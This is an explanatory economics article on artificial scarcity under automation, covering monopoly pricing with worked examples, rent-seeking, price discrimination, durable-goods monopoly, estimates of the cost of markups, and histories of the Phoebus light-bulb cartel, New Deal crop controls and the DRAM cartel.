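# Artificial scarcity under automation: monopoly, rent-seeking and concentrated ownership

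## What artificial scarcity is, and the question automation raises

Artificial scarcity is a shortage that exists because someone restricts supply or access, even though producers could supply more at a cost buyers would pay. A song file and a plot of land in a city centre are both scarce in the everyday sense that people have to pay for them, but only the song is artificially scarce. Nobody can copy the plot, but anyone with a computer can copy the file in a second for almost nothing, without taking it away from whoever already has it.

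Copyright law keeps the song scarce. In the United States, copyright in a work created since 1978 lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*. If an employee made the work for an employer, copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner. Until it expires, anyone who makes and sells copies of the song without permission breaks the law, however little each copy costs to produce.

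The English economist David Ricardo gave the classic account of natural scarcity, using the example of farmland, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He supposed three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters (an old measure of grain) of corn for the same spending on labour and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population needs the second grade, the owner of the best land can charge ten quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying ten for the best land or nothing for the next. When the third grade comes into use, the charge on the best land rises to twenty. The rent is a result of the shortage, not its cause. Ricardo concluded that corn would be no cheaper if the landlords gave up all their rent, because the price would still have to cover the cost of growing corn on the worst land in use. He allowed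 that a good location can earn rent just as good soil does, and a central plot is an extreme case.

Maurice Dobb, a Marxist economist, thought part of this argument was true only by definition, because Ricardo had defined the land that sets the price as the land that pays no rent. But in *An Introduction to Economics*, Dobb (1932) granted the main point that the landlord is passive and the high price comes from a limit in nature, not from institutions that people could change. Whether a limit comes from nature or from such institutions is a workable test for artificial scarcity, though many goods don't fall cleanly on one side. A plot of land has a fixed area, but a planning rule may also cap the number of flats on it, which adds an artificial shortage to the natural one.

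Artificial scarcity is not necessarily bad. Someone has to write and record a song before anyone can copy it, and if copies were free from the first day, they might never recover the expense. *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society* (Lemley and Desai, 2023) describes intellectual property law as a deliberate answer to this problem. The state lets the creator control the number of copies and the price, and accepts some shortage in exchange for more creation.

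### What a song costs, and who gets the difference

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For a song file it is close to zero, because a song is non-rival, meaning one more person can use it without leaving less for others. A loaf of bread is rival, and one more loaf takes more flour. Marginal cost also depends on whose costs are counted. Apple's iTunes store sold songs at $0.99 each and reportedly paid the record labels about $0.70 a song, so one more sale cost Apple about 70 cents. For the artist, the label and the store taken together, it cost almost nothing.

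A markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost, so a markup of 1.6 means the price is 60% above marginal cost. Apple's markup on those songs was about 1.4. For the three parties together, marginal cost is zero, so the ratio has no finite value, which is one reason to read markup figures for digital goods with care.

A monopoly, in the strict sense, is a market with a single seller. Copyright gives its owner a monopoly over one song but not over music, so a listener who finds the price too high can buy a different song. The owner's power over the price depends on how good the substitutes are.

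Shiller and Waldfogel (2009), in *Music for a Song*, estimated the effects of such a monopoly. In January 2008 they asked 463 undergraduates at the Wharton business school to listen to clips of the 50 top songs on iTunes and write down the most they would pay for each if a single authorised source sold it. Since copying costs nothing, the sum of those amounts is the whole value of the songs to the students. They then calculated that, if every song had the same price, $2.30 would bring in the most money. At that price sellers collect 27% of the value, buyers keep 44% as the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, and the remaining 29% goes to nobody.

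That 29% is deadweight loss, the value of trades that would benefit buyer and seller but do not happen because the price is above marginal cost. A student who values a song at $1 goes without it, although sending it would cost nothing. The percentages come from the stated preferences of students at one business school, so they don't measure the music market. A second survey a year later, with a broader choice of songs, gave nearly the same split.

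The sellers' 27% raises the question of economic rent, which is income above what is enough to keep a person, machine or resource in its present use. The city plot would stay where it is even if its owner collected nothing, so everything a tenant pays for the bare ground is economic rent. Monopoly profit is the economic rent that a seller earns because something keeps rivals out. Part of the revenue from a hit song may be monopoly profit, and part covers the cost of making it and of the songs that failed.

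Rent-seeking is spending resources to win or keep an economic rent without producing more. The Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 lengthened US copyright on existing works. Any money a company spent lobbying for a longer term on its old songs was rent-seeking, because those songs had already been written.

### Held-back output, kept gains and natural limits

Suppose machines halve the cost of making a good, but ordinary people feel no richer. People who complain that "the owners are keeping it scarce" may be describing any of three situations, which call for different remedies.

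In one case, the owner holds output back. The seller of the $2.30 song, for example, earns more from fewer buyers than from many, so some people go without a song that would cost nothing to give them. Economists expect a firm with no rivals in AI to do the same. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist AI producer that restricts output, which slows the economy's move to AI, and takes part of the gain as pure profit. This is artificial scarcity in the strict sense, and some of the benefit of automation is lost to everyone.

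In another case, output grows and the owner keeps the gain. Shiller and Waldfogel also calculated what would happen if the seller could charge each student a personal price. Using the 2008 answers, they found that revenue would rise by two thirds and the buyers' gain would fall by a third, while the deadweight loss, or wasted value, would shrink. If a seller could charge every person exactly what each song was worth to them, everyone who valued a song would get it, and the seller would have all the value.

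An owner can keep the gain even with no power over the price. A factory with a better machine than its competitors can sell at the going rate and keep the saving. Ricardo remarked that if newly built machines were always worse than the old ones, the owners of the best machines would collect rent just as the owners of the best fields do. Ordinarily others can build a machine as good, so the rent lasts only while something stops them, such as a patent, a secret or a shortage of parts.

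Other goods stay scarce whoever owns them. Transferring the city plot to the council, a charity or all the residents in equal shares changes who collects the rent, but there is still only one plot. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI may make design, analysis and other cognitive services very cheap, while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited. Cheap automated goods can even make land more expensive. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), the rent on a fixed asset rises when people spend less in total on the automated good and use the savings to bid for the asset. The rent falls if the low price leads people to buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises.

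New competitors can solve the problem of firms holding back output. They do less about the extra profit an owner makes from having the best machine, at least until they have equally good machines. A government that dislikes that profit may turn to taxes or wider share ownership. Neither competition nor a change of owner creates more land in a city centre, although changing the planning rules may allow more flats on the existing land.

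### Concentrated ownership and monopoly

The fear that a few people will own everything can come true without the fear that a few firms will control every market, and vice versa. People often conflate the two in popular arguments about automation.

Concentrated ownership affects who receives income, while monopoly affects price and output. If three families owned all the robot factories in a country through twenty firms that competed hard for every order, robots would sell for little more than they cost to make. The families would still receive a large part of the nation's income because they owned so much capital. If instead a single firm owned the only robot factory and had millions of shareholders, many of them through pension funds, robots would be expensive but the profits would be spread widely. Concentrated ownership and monopoly can also reinforce each other. The three families, for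 example, would have an obvious reason to stop their firms competing.

In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (IZA World of Labor), the labour economist Richard Freeman isolates the effect of ownership with a thought experiment about a robot that can do your job as well as you do and earn what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and no longer have to work for it. If someone else owns it, the owner collects your former pay and you have to look for a worse-paid job. The robot does the same work in both cases, and neither involves a monopoly. Freeman's remedy is for workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, especially through shares in the firms that employ them.

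The remedy addresses the problem he posed, but it would do little about a monopoly. If workers held shares in the only robot maker, they would receive dividends, but customers who could not afford its robots would still go without. Breaking up the firm would lower the price but might leave the same people owning the shares.

The labour share, the most common statistic in this debate, is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and firms. The labour share fell in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009, according to the figures Freeman used. A fall can come from machines doing more of the work in highly competitive industries, from firms raising their markups, or from both, and the labour share alone can't be used to distinguish these causes.

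The labour share does not show whether workers are poorer. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses a scenario from economists at the AI company Anthropic. In its extreme version, the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2% by 2030, and national output is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a whole therefore receive almost exactly what they would have received without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), and all the extra output goes to owners. Some workers could still lose a great deal, depending on how the total is divided among them.

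### Two expectations

When machines make a good much cheaper to produce, does it also become cheap to buy? This question used to concern mainly books and songs, but automation extends it to physical goods. Lemley (2014), a law professor, pointed out that 3D printers, gene synthesis and general-purpose robots separate an object's design from its making, as the internet did for music. Once a machine can turn a file into a chair for the price of the wood, most of what remains to pay for is the file, which is non-rival, so one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. As more goods become like songs in this way, there could be more shortages that exist only because someone chose to create them.

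Economists have studied the problem since at least Ricardo's time, mainly in terms of prices and rents. Marxist writers have put more weight on property, and Peter Frase gave the name "rentism" to a future in which machines could provide plenty but owners charge for the designs. In law, *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World* examines goods that firms can make at or near zero marginal cost. It also suggests that the high initial cost of software, recorded music and video may be falling. If so, the usual defence of prices above marginal cost weakens, because sellers have less to recover.

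One expectation is that competition will pass the lower costs on to buyers. Lemley and Desai give the textbook reasoning that a producer who charges a high price for something cheap to make earns a large profit at first, but the profit attracts competitors, who undercut the price until it settles at marginal cost. A producer who holds back supply in such a market loses customers to rivals.

The opposite view is that owners will keep supply tight and prices high. Jennifer Howard (2025), a policy fellow at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that firms in concentrated industries profit from scarcity and work to preserve it. When a few sellers share a market, none gains much by expanding, since more output would lower the price for all. They can also buy promising new competitors, lock partners into exclusive contracts and use large patent holdings to block cheaper versions. She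 cites the four airlines that control over two thirds of the US industry and have cut service to cities across the country. Her opinion piece does not estimate how much of any price is due to such tactics rather than to fuel, wages or regulation.

Yet Howard accepts the textbook account that rivals in a competitive market would step in and undo an artificial shortage. The two camps agree that owners would like to create such shortages and that competition would stop them. They disagree about how often rivals can enter the market, a question of evidence whose answer may differ from one good to another.

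Lemley describes intellectual property as a device for creating scarcity, but doubts that it can hold back abundance, just as farm subsidies did not keep everyone on the land. His main evidence is that 50,000 lawsuits failed to stop people copying music. But that evidence comes from a case where people needed only a home computer to become, in effect, rival suppliers, whereas a firm that wants to compete with the owner of a chip factory has to build another chip factory.

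## How a monopolist sets price and output when automation cuts its costs

Suppose one person owns the only chip factory and nobody can build another. The owner can set any price, but buyers decide how many chips to buy at that price. If the owner raises the price, they earn more on each chip but sell fewer, so the most profitable price is somewhere between the cost of a chip and the most that anyone would pay.

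### The monopoly rule

Marginal revenue is the extra money a firm takes in by selling one more unit. For a small firm in a competitive market, it equals the going price, because the firm's output is too small to affect the price. A monopolist that charges everyone the same has to lower its price to find one more buyer, so it earns a little less on every unit it could have sold anyway.

Suppose a monopolist faces the demand P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number sold, so it can sell 20 units at a price of 80 or 21 at 79. Selling 20 units brings in 1,600, and selling 21 brings in 1,659. The 21st buyer pays 79, but revenue rises by only 59 because the other 20 buyers now pay 1 less each. If each unit costs 60 to make, the 21st would lower profit by 1. The 20th adds 61 to revenue and so raises profit by 1, which is why the monopolist stops at 20.

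A monopolist maximizes profit by producing until marginal revenue equals marginal cost. Revenue here is (100 − Q) × Q, so marginal revenue is 100 − 2Q. If each unit costs c, the monopolist sells (100 − c)/2 units at a price of (100 + c)/2. Competing firms would push the price down to c and sell 100 − c units, twice as many.

The rule can be written for any demand curve with the help of the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. One more sale brings in the price P, but the lower price on all the other units costs the seller P/ε. Marginal revenue is therefore P − P/ε. Setting it equal to marginal cost, MC, gives

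(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

The left side is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner formalised in 1934. It measures the share of the price above marginal cost. In the example, raising the price from 80 to 81, or 1.25%, loses one sale in 20, or 5%, so the elasticity is 4. The index is (80 − 60)/80, or one quarter, which matches the formula.

A monopolist always sets a price at which the elasticity of demand is at least one. If elasticity were below one, it could raise its price, take in more money from fewer sales, and save the cost of the units it no longer made.

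### Cutting the cost from 60 to 10 to nothing

Now let automation cut the unit cost from 60 to 10, and then to zero.

| Unit cost | Competitive output | Monopoly output | Monopoly price | Monopoly profit | Buyers' gain under monopoly | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

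The deadweight loss comes from the units that a competitive market would sell and the monopolist does not. At a cost of 60, there are 20 such units, each worth between 60 and 80 to the people who go without them. The lost gain falls from 20 on the first unit to zero on the last, for a total of ½ × 20 × 20 = 200.

Automation raises even a monopolist's output, from 20 to 45 to 50, and lowers its price. The monopolist's profit rises fivefold when the cost drops to 10, so in this market it won't leave the better machine idle. But it also holds back more units, 50 instead of 20, because competitive output grows faster than its own. Buyers get only half of each saving, so when the cost drops by 50, the price drops by 25.

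In every row, the deadweight loss is a quarter of the value the market could create, so it grows in proportion as automation raises that value. The zero-cost row resembles the market for songs, where Shiller and Waldfogel estimate the loss at 29% when the seller charges a single price. The Lerner index rises from 0.25 to 0.82 to 1 even as the price falls, so a rising markup does not by itself mean that buyers are worse off.

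Buyers can be worse off if the market was competitive before automation. Suppose many workshops make the good by hand for 60 a unit and sell it at that price, and one firm then takes over the whole market with a machine that nobody else has. The monopoly price is below 60 only if the machine's unit cost is below 20. At exactly 20, the firm sells the same 40 units at the same price, and the whole saving of 1,600 goes to the owner. If the workshops had been selling at 40, buyers would lose even if the machine cut the unit cost to zero. The firm would then charge 50 and sell 50 units, where the workshops sold 60. Buyers' gain would fall from 1,800 to 1,250, while the owner would earn 2,500.

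This depends on the workshops having closed permanently. If they could reopen and still make the good for 40, the machine's owner could not charge more than 40, and buyers would be no worse off than before. In general, a monopolist cannot charge more than it costs to produce by the old method as long as someone can return to that method.

The competitive column also leaves out the cost of developing the machine, which raises the same problem as the cost of recording a song. If the machine cost 2,000 to develop, a monopolist expecting a profit of 2,500 would develop it, but a firm expecting to sell at cost would not. Unless a government or someone else paid for development, the realistic alternative to a machine-made good at 50 would be a hand-made one at 60.

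### When the price follows the cost down

The price in the example never goes below 50 because demand is a straight line. Buyers eventually run out of uses for the good, and at 100 units they would not take another for free. The elasticity of demand falls as the price falls and reaches one at a price of 50, below which no monopolist cuts its price.

Suppose instead that the elasticity is 2 at every price. The Lerner formula then gives a price of twice the cost. To keep the numbers comparable, let demand be Q = 144,000/P², so that competing firms with a cost of 60 again sell 40 units. A monopolist with that cost charges 120 and sells 10. When automation cuts the cost to 10, the monopolist charges 20 and sells 360, while competing firms would sell 1,440. As the cost falls towards zero, so does the price, but output stays at a quarter of the competitive level.

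Buyers do better in a market like this. If one firm monopolises it during automation, they gain once the cost falls below half the old competitive price, whatever that price was. The deadweight loss is again a quarter of the possible value, and it grows from 600 to 3,600 as the cost drops from 60 to 10. The shortage in units also becomes much larger, though few people would call a good scarce after its price had fallen from 120 to 20.

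Whether prices stay permanently high for goods that have become cheap to make depends on whether buyers keep finding new uses for them as the price falls. A listener wants only one copy of a song, so demand runs out, much as it does on a straight-line demand curve. Demand for electricity or computing power may stay elastic for far longer, but not forever. With an elasticity of 2, total spending on the good doubles each time the price halves, and people's incomes are limited. The elasticity eventually has to drop towards one, and from then on the monopolist's price falls more slowly than its cost.

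### Charging each buyer a different price

Personal prices, like those Shiller and Waldfogel tried out for songs, remove the seller's reason to hold back output. In the extreme case, which economists call perfect price discrimination, every buyer pays what the good is worth to them. With a cost of 10, the seller in the example would sell the competitive output of 90 units, the first for almost 100 and the last for 10. It would collect the full surplus of 4,050, and the buyers, who gain 1,012.5 under a single monopoly price, would gain nothing.

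A seller can do the same with less information by combining an access fee with a usage fee. Suppose demand comes from 100 identical customers, each of whom would use 0.9 units at a price of 10. The seller charges 10 per unit, which is its cost, so nobody cuts back. It also charges each customer 40.5 for access, the full value of their use beyond the usage fee. When customers differ, an access fee set for heavy users shuts out light ones. The seller then usually earns more with a smaller access fee and a usage price above cost, which brings back some of the shortage. A supplier of AI models could charge either way.

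Such schemes fail if people who pay little can resell to people who would pay more. They also require good estimates of what each customer would pay, which data and software are improving. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Hedges (2026) distinguished dynamic pricing, which changes prices in real time, from surveillance pricing, which does so using extensive behavioural data that sellers collect without consumers' awareness or informed consent. At the same hearing, Hepner (2026), citing a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff study, gave the example of shoppers whom a seller treats as less sensitive to price because they once chose rushed delivery.

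The best evidence on how common this is comes from Britain. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reported a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 firms over the three months to January 2026. Personalised pricing was widespread in every consumer-facing sector, but most of it was simple, such as loyalty cards and discounts for online accounts. The survey found that 21% of firms used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors, and 31% expected to do so within a year. Fear of a customer backlash may be holding firms back more than technical limits.

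Lombardelli and Patel found no sign so far that the new methods raise prices overall. About 80% of UK hotel room rates now change at least once a month, up from around 15% in 2005, yet hotel prices have risen roughly in line with those of other services. This is reassuring about prices that move with demand, but it is weak evidence about prices that differ from person to person, because an average can stay the same while some customers pay more and others less.

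A monopolist with good data can take more of the value from each buyer, whereas rivals with the same data may use it to undercut each other and win customers. Lombardelli and Patel also point to experiments in which pricing algorithms that were not told to collude learned that constant undercutting reduced profits, and drifted to prices above the competitive level. They say such collusion is still rare.

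In another Bank survey, 44% of households thought they would pay more in coming years because some firms use technology to set prices dynamically, and 8% thought they would pay less. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026), US state legislators introduced over 40 bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws.

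*Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026) argues against surveillance pricing on grounds of fairness, which is mostly about who gets the value. A ban could, however, increase scarcity. If a monopolist has to go back to a single price, the buyers it used to charge most will save money, but some of those it used to charge least will find the good too expensive. A ban does not price buyers out this way in a market where rivals already keep the price close to marginal cost.

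### Why the owner of a machine may prefer to lease it

A monopolist that sells robots can have less power over price because robots last for years. Ronald Coase raised the problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), with the example of someone who owns all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at the monopoly price, the owner would gain by selling more to the remaining buyers at a slightly lower price, and would then have reason to keep lowering it. Buyers who expect this wait. If the owner can cut the price quickly enough, Coase argued, hardly anyone will pay more than marginal cost even on the first day, and the monopoly will sell as much as a competitive market would. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

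Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, made the argument precise with a market that lasts two periods. In a version with the numbers used above, a robot costs nothing to make and lasts two years, and the value of using robots for one year follows P = 100 − Q. An owner who rents them out charges 50 a year for 50 robots and takes in 5,000 over the two years. An owner who sells would like to sell 50 robots at 100 each, also for 5,000, and then stop. But in the second year, it is profitable to sell more robots at a lower price to people who still don't have one. Buyers know this and will not pay 100 in the first year. The most the seller can earn is 4,500, by selling 40 robots at 90 in the first year and 30 more at 30 in the second.

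Renting removes the temptation because the owner still has all the robots, and putting more of them on the market would lower the rent on every one. Coase had suggested leasing as the solution, according to Waldman's 2004 survey, *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*. Bulow later showed that a seller might also make the product less durable than it should be, so that units already sold reduce later demand less. Leasing also keeps customers from reselling their machines, which would limit what the maker can charge for new ones. A subscription to an AI model is a lease in this sense.

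In the two-year example, buyers do better when the owner has to sell rather than rent. Seventy robots are in use in the second year instead of 50, and buyers gain 3,250 in total instead of 2,500. But *A Note on Welfare in the Durable-Goods Monopoly* (Malueg and Solow, 1989) showed that a law forcing machine makers to sell can raise or lower welfare, depending on the shape of the demand for rentals. In some cases both the owner and the customers are better off with renting.

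The Coase conjecture probably gives buyers little protection. Selling to a whole market at once takes a large factory or a large sales force, and even the owner of all the land would have to hire and train agents. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) adds the cost of this capacity to the model. However small that cost is, the seller will not pay to expand when only a few buyers are left. Buyers therefore expect prices to fall slowly, and many buy early. The seller earns at least 29.8% of the full monopoly profit, compared with almost none under Coase's argument.

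The conjecture also assumes a very large number of tiny buyers. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that both the conjecture and Bulow's result that renting is always more profitable than selling fail when the number of buyers is finite. Waldman doubts that the problem arises often in practice, because sellers can promise in a contract not to cut prices later, or build a reputation for not doing so. A firm with the only good robot would have several ways to keep its price up, and leasing is the simplest.

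### What monopoly costs an economy

A pure monopoly might cause a deadweight loss of a quarter of all possible value in one market, as in the worked example. Most markets have more than one seller, and economists' estimates of the loss across a whole economy have differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Harberger (2009), in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, a reprint of a 1954 paper, used the profit rates of 73 US manufacturing industries in 1924–28 to calculate how much buyers would gain if capital and labour moved until profit rates were equal. For example, an industry that earns 20% on capital of $10 million when the average industry earns 10% has $1 million of excess profit, which Harberger took to mean that its price is too high and its output too small. Assuming constant unit costs and a demand elasticity of one in every industry, he put the gain at $59 million a year, less than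 a tenth of 1% of national income.

Harberger then tried to make the figure larger. Adjusting for patents and goodwill in the firms' accounts raised it to $81 million, though some of this had nothing to do with monopoly, since profit rates also differ in a growing competitive economy. He next assumed that a third of all manufacturing profit came from monopoly, a share he considered implausibly high, and assigned it to the industries where it would do the most damage. The loss was still no more than a thirteenth of 1% of national income, and he wrote that he was "amazed at this result." He did not count the income that monopoly moves from buyers to owners, or what firms spend to win a monopoly.

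Other economists applied his approach to tariffs and also found trivial costs, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*.

The method gives small estimates because the loss depends on the square of the gap between price and cost. With an elasticity of one, a price 5% above cost wastes only about an eighth of 1% of an industry's sales. But an elasticity of one is hard to reconcile with the Lerner formula, which implies that a profit-maximising monopolist whose price is 5% above cost faces an elasticity of about 21. At that elasticity, the same gap wastes roughly twenty times as much.

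Harberger made this choice because he was comparing whole industries, and people do not easily replace cosmetics with bread. But two brands of the same product are much closer substitutes, and an industry average hides differences between the firms that make them. He knew that some of his industries were too broad but judged the resulting error small.

Both points mattered a great deal. Kamerschen's thesis estimated a separate elasticity for each industry and put the loss at roughly 6% of national income. The 2019 revision of Baqaee and Farhi's *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2017) used data on individual firms and calculated that removing markups would raise US productivity by about 15%, or between 10% and 25% depending on how the markups were measured.

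Most of that gain comes from differences in markups between firms. If every firm had a markup of 1.3, relative prices would still reflect relative costs, so markups would not distort buyers' choices between products. When one firm has a markup of 1.6 and its competitor 1.1, the first sells too little and the second too much. Markups vary more between firms in the same industry than between industries, so most of this variation does not appear in Harberger's industry data. Firms also buy from each other, which spreads the distortions along supply chains and almost triples the estimated loss.

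The 15% estimate is tentative. Baqaee and Farhi had to rely on a commercial database of companies that may not represent the whole economy, and to guess at supply links between firms from industry totals. They also held technology fixed, so the figure ignores inventions that firms would not have made without the prospect of a high markup. *How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2023) also found that the costs can be large. It attributed most of them to misallocation between firms and to the overall level of markups, which works like a tax on all output. An earlier version of the study had a lower total than Baqaee and Farhi's, mainly because it counted only markup differences related to firm size.

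Estimates for single industries or for listed companies fall in between. Chow, Kasahara and Sugita (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function*, compared three Chilean manufacturing industries in 1996 with how they would have looked if every firm had charged marginal cost. The loss was about 3% to 6% of each industry's revenue. Pellegrino (2023), in *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, studied US public companies, using product descriptions in their annual filings to identify which ones compete. He put the loss from limited competition at 11.5% of total value in 2019, up from 7.9% in the mid-1990s. Buyers gained 31% less than they would have at marginal-cost prices. About three fifths of the loss came from producing the wrong mix of goods and the rest from producing too little overall.

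These companies are still far from the single seller in the worked example, who keeps twice as much of the value as the buyers do. In the published version of *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, Pellegrino (2025) estimated that buyers of US public companies' products gain almost three times as much as the companies earn in profit. In the 2023 version, Pellegrino also calculated that if one owner held every firm and ran them all as a single monopoly, total value would be about a tenth lower than it is now and buyers' gain would be about 38% lower.

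## How producers have held back output, and how long it lasted

Someone who owned every company in an economy could restrict output by giving orders. Separate firms have to agree to do it, and each can then gain by breaking the agreement. The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that owners routinely restricted output anyway. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen (1921) argued that machine industry can produce far more than people will buy at a profitable price, so managers keep plants and workers partly idle. He called this "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase that a radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World, used for go-slows by workers.

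His main example was the aftermath of the First World War, when people lacked food, clothing and fuel while factories that could have supplied them slowed down. He also gave a financial reason for the slowdown. Companies had issued securities on the strength of their boom profits and owed fixed payments on them, so a fall in earnings could bankrupt them.

Veblen gave no figures, and a factory can stand idle in a slump without anyone planning a shortage. A firm too small to affect the price also gains nothing by idling its own machines. Veblen partly conceded this, writing that firms restricting output separately worked at cross-purposes and that even a reasonable amount of collusion would not be enough without government help, such as a tariff on imports.

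### Light bulbs that lasted 1,000 hours

In 1924, the world's main light-bulb makers, including Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and the foreign subsidiaries of General Electric (GE), signed an agreement meant to run until 1955. They used a Swiss company called Phoebus to divide the world into zones and give each maker a sales quota. According to EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*, they also set the life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours, down from the 1,500 to 2,000 that had been common.

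The cartel made its members' factories send samples to a laboratory in Switzerland, and fined them if their bulbs lasted too long or they sold more than their quota. Some members tried to cheat with bulbs designed for a higher voltage, which last longer on an ordinary supply. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014), drawing on research by the historian Markus Krajewski, quotes the head of Philips complaining to a GE executive that after "strenuous efforts" to escape long-life lamps, the industry must not go back to them.

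The average life of a standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34. Sales rose from 335.7 million bulbs in 1926–27 to 420.8 million in 1930–31, and prices stayed nearly stable although bulbs became cheaper to make. If average life had fallen by a fifth by 1930–31, buyers were getting about the same total hours of light as four years earlier, despite buying a quarter more bulbs.

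The 1,000-hour limit is weaker evidence of a plot than people often suppose, because a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity. Britain's Monopolies Commission accepted 1,000 hours as a reasonable compromise in 1951, though a US court had found in 1949 that GE chose bulb lives mainly for profit. The sales quotas and stable prices are harder to defend on engineering grounds.

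The cartel began to weaken within six years. GE's basic patents expired in 1929, 1930 and 1933. Aura Light's *A story from LUMA to LED* describes how Sweden's co-operative movement, which wanted cheaper bulbs for its shops, opened its own factory in Stockholm in 1930. Members' sales fell by more than 20% between 1930 and 1933 while the overall lighting market grew. The Second World War then made co-ordination impossible, and the agreement lapsed in 1940. National arrangements outlived it. In Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, a minister reported that members of a lamp makers' association still supplied about 60% of the market and agreed among themselves to restrict competition.

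### Paying farmers to grow less

American farmers in the 1930s could not have run a cartel like Phoebus, because there were millions of them and no single farmer could affect the price of cotton or wheat. They had large unsold stocks, and prices were falling. Many were also replacing horses with tractors, and the number of tractors rose from about 0.9 million in 1930 to 1.6 million in 1940.

Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of May 1933, the federal government organised the cut in output. Cotton was already planted, so officials paid growers more than $100 million to plough up about 10.4 million acres, roughly a quarter of the crop. The government also bought and slaughtered about six million young pigs. A tax on food and textile processors paid for the programme. The average cotton price rose from about 6.5 cents a pound in 1932 to 10 cents in 1933 and 12 cents in 1934, though the falling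 value of the dollar and government loans to growers also pushed it up.

The programme limited acreage rather than output, so growers could legally get round it by leaving their worst land idle and putting more fertiliser on the rest. Even after the ploughing-up, the 1933 harvest was about 13 million bales, almost the same as the year before. Congress then taxed cotton sold above a quota, and the 1934 crop fell to 9.6 million bales. Controls weakened when the Supreme Court struck down the original act in 1936, and in 1937 growers harvested a record of nearly 19 million bales. Growers in Brazil and elsewhere were also expanding, helped by the higher American price.

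A new law in 1938 allowed compulsory quotas if two thirds of a crop's growers voted for them. The quotas could limit even what farmers grew for their own use, which no private cartel could have done. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer allowed to grow 11.1 acres of wheat, sowed 23 and said the extra was for use on his own farm. The government fined him 49 cents for each extra bushel, and the Supreme Court upheld the penalty in 1942.

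Such restrictions lasted for generations. In 1983 the government idled about 78 million acres, and the corn harvest fell by half, partly because of a drought. Congress ended most annual acreage controls in 1996. Tobacco quotas lasted until 2004, when Congress abolished them and had cigarette makers fund about $10 billion in compensation.

The payments also sped up mechanisation and did little for the poorest farm workers. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013) found in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* that the cotton programme pushed out sharecroppers, who farmed a landlord's fields in return for part of the crop. Landlords who left land idle needed fewer sharecroppers.

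### Memory chips, 1998 to 2002

DRAM, the working memory of a computer, is made in very expensive factories. Makers lose money when prices fall, but rarely shut a plant they have already paid for. Between 1998 and 2002, managers at Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, Micron and other makers exchanged information and agreed on the prices they would charge large computer companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

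They had no testing laboratory and no court to enforce the deal, which held poorly. Prices collapsed in 2001 as demand for computers fell. Hynix was close to bankruptcy, but its creditors, several of them controlled by the South Korean state, rescued it, which kept its factories producing. When prices jumped in early 2002, Michael Dell publicly complained of cartel-like behaviour.

The US Justice Department opened its investigation that June, and the cartel ended. Micron confessed in return for immunity. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty and together paid about $730 million in US fines. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers €331 million.

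Memory makers have since been able to restrain supply without an agreement. Buyers sued Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (Hynix's new name), alleging that the three had co-ordinated limits on production from 2016. A US appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because each firm could have held back independently, expecting more output to lower prices. Independent restraint may affect buyers in the same way as collusion, but US law generally requires proof of an agreement. This is one reason the 2026 memory shortage is hard to judge from prices alone.

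### How long cartels last

Phoebus lasted about 15 years and the memory cartel about four. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of many cartels and found an average life of about five years, but many cartels collapse within a year and many others last five to ten. Of 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six. A few cartels last for decades, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, which ran for a century before its first breakdown.

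Other samples give similar figures. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, about a fifth lasted less than three months, and the longest ran for around twenty years.

These numbers leave out cartels that were never caught. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published opinions on how many cartels authorities uncover, most of which put the share at only 10% to 33%. Undetected cartels may last longer, since detection is one of the things that ends a cartel. However, some long-lived agreements had little effect on prices.

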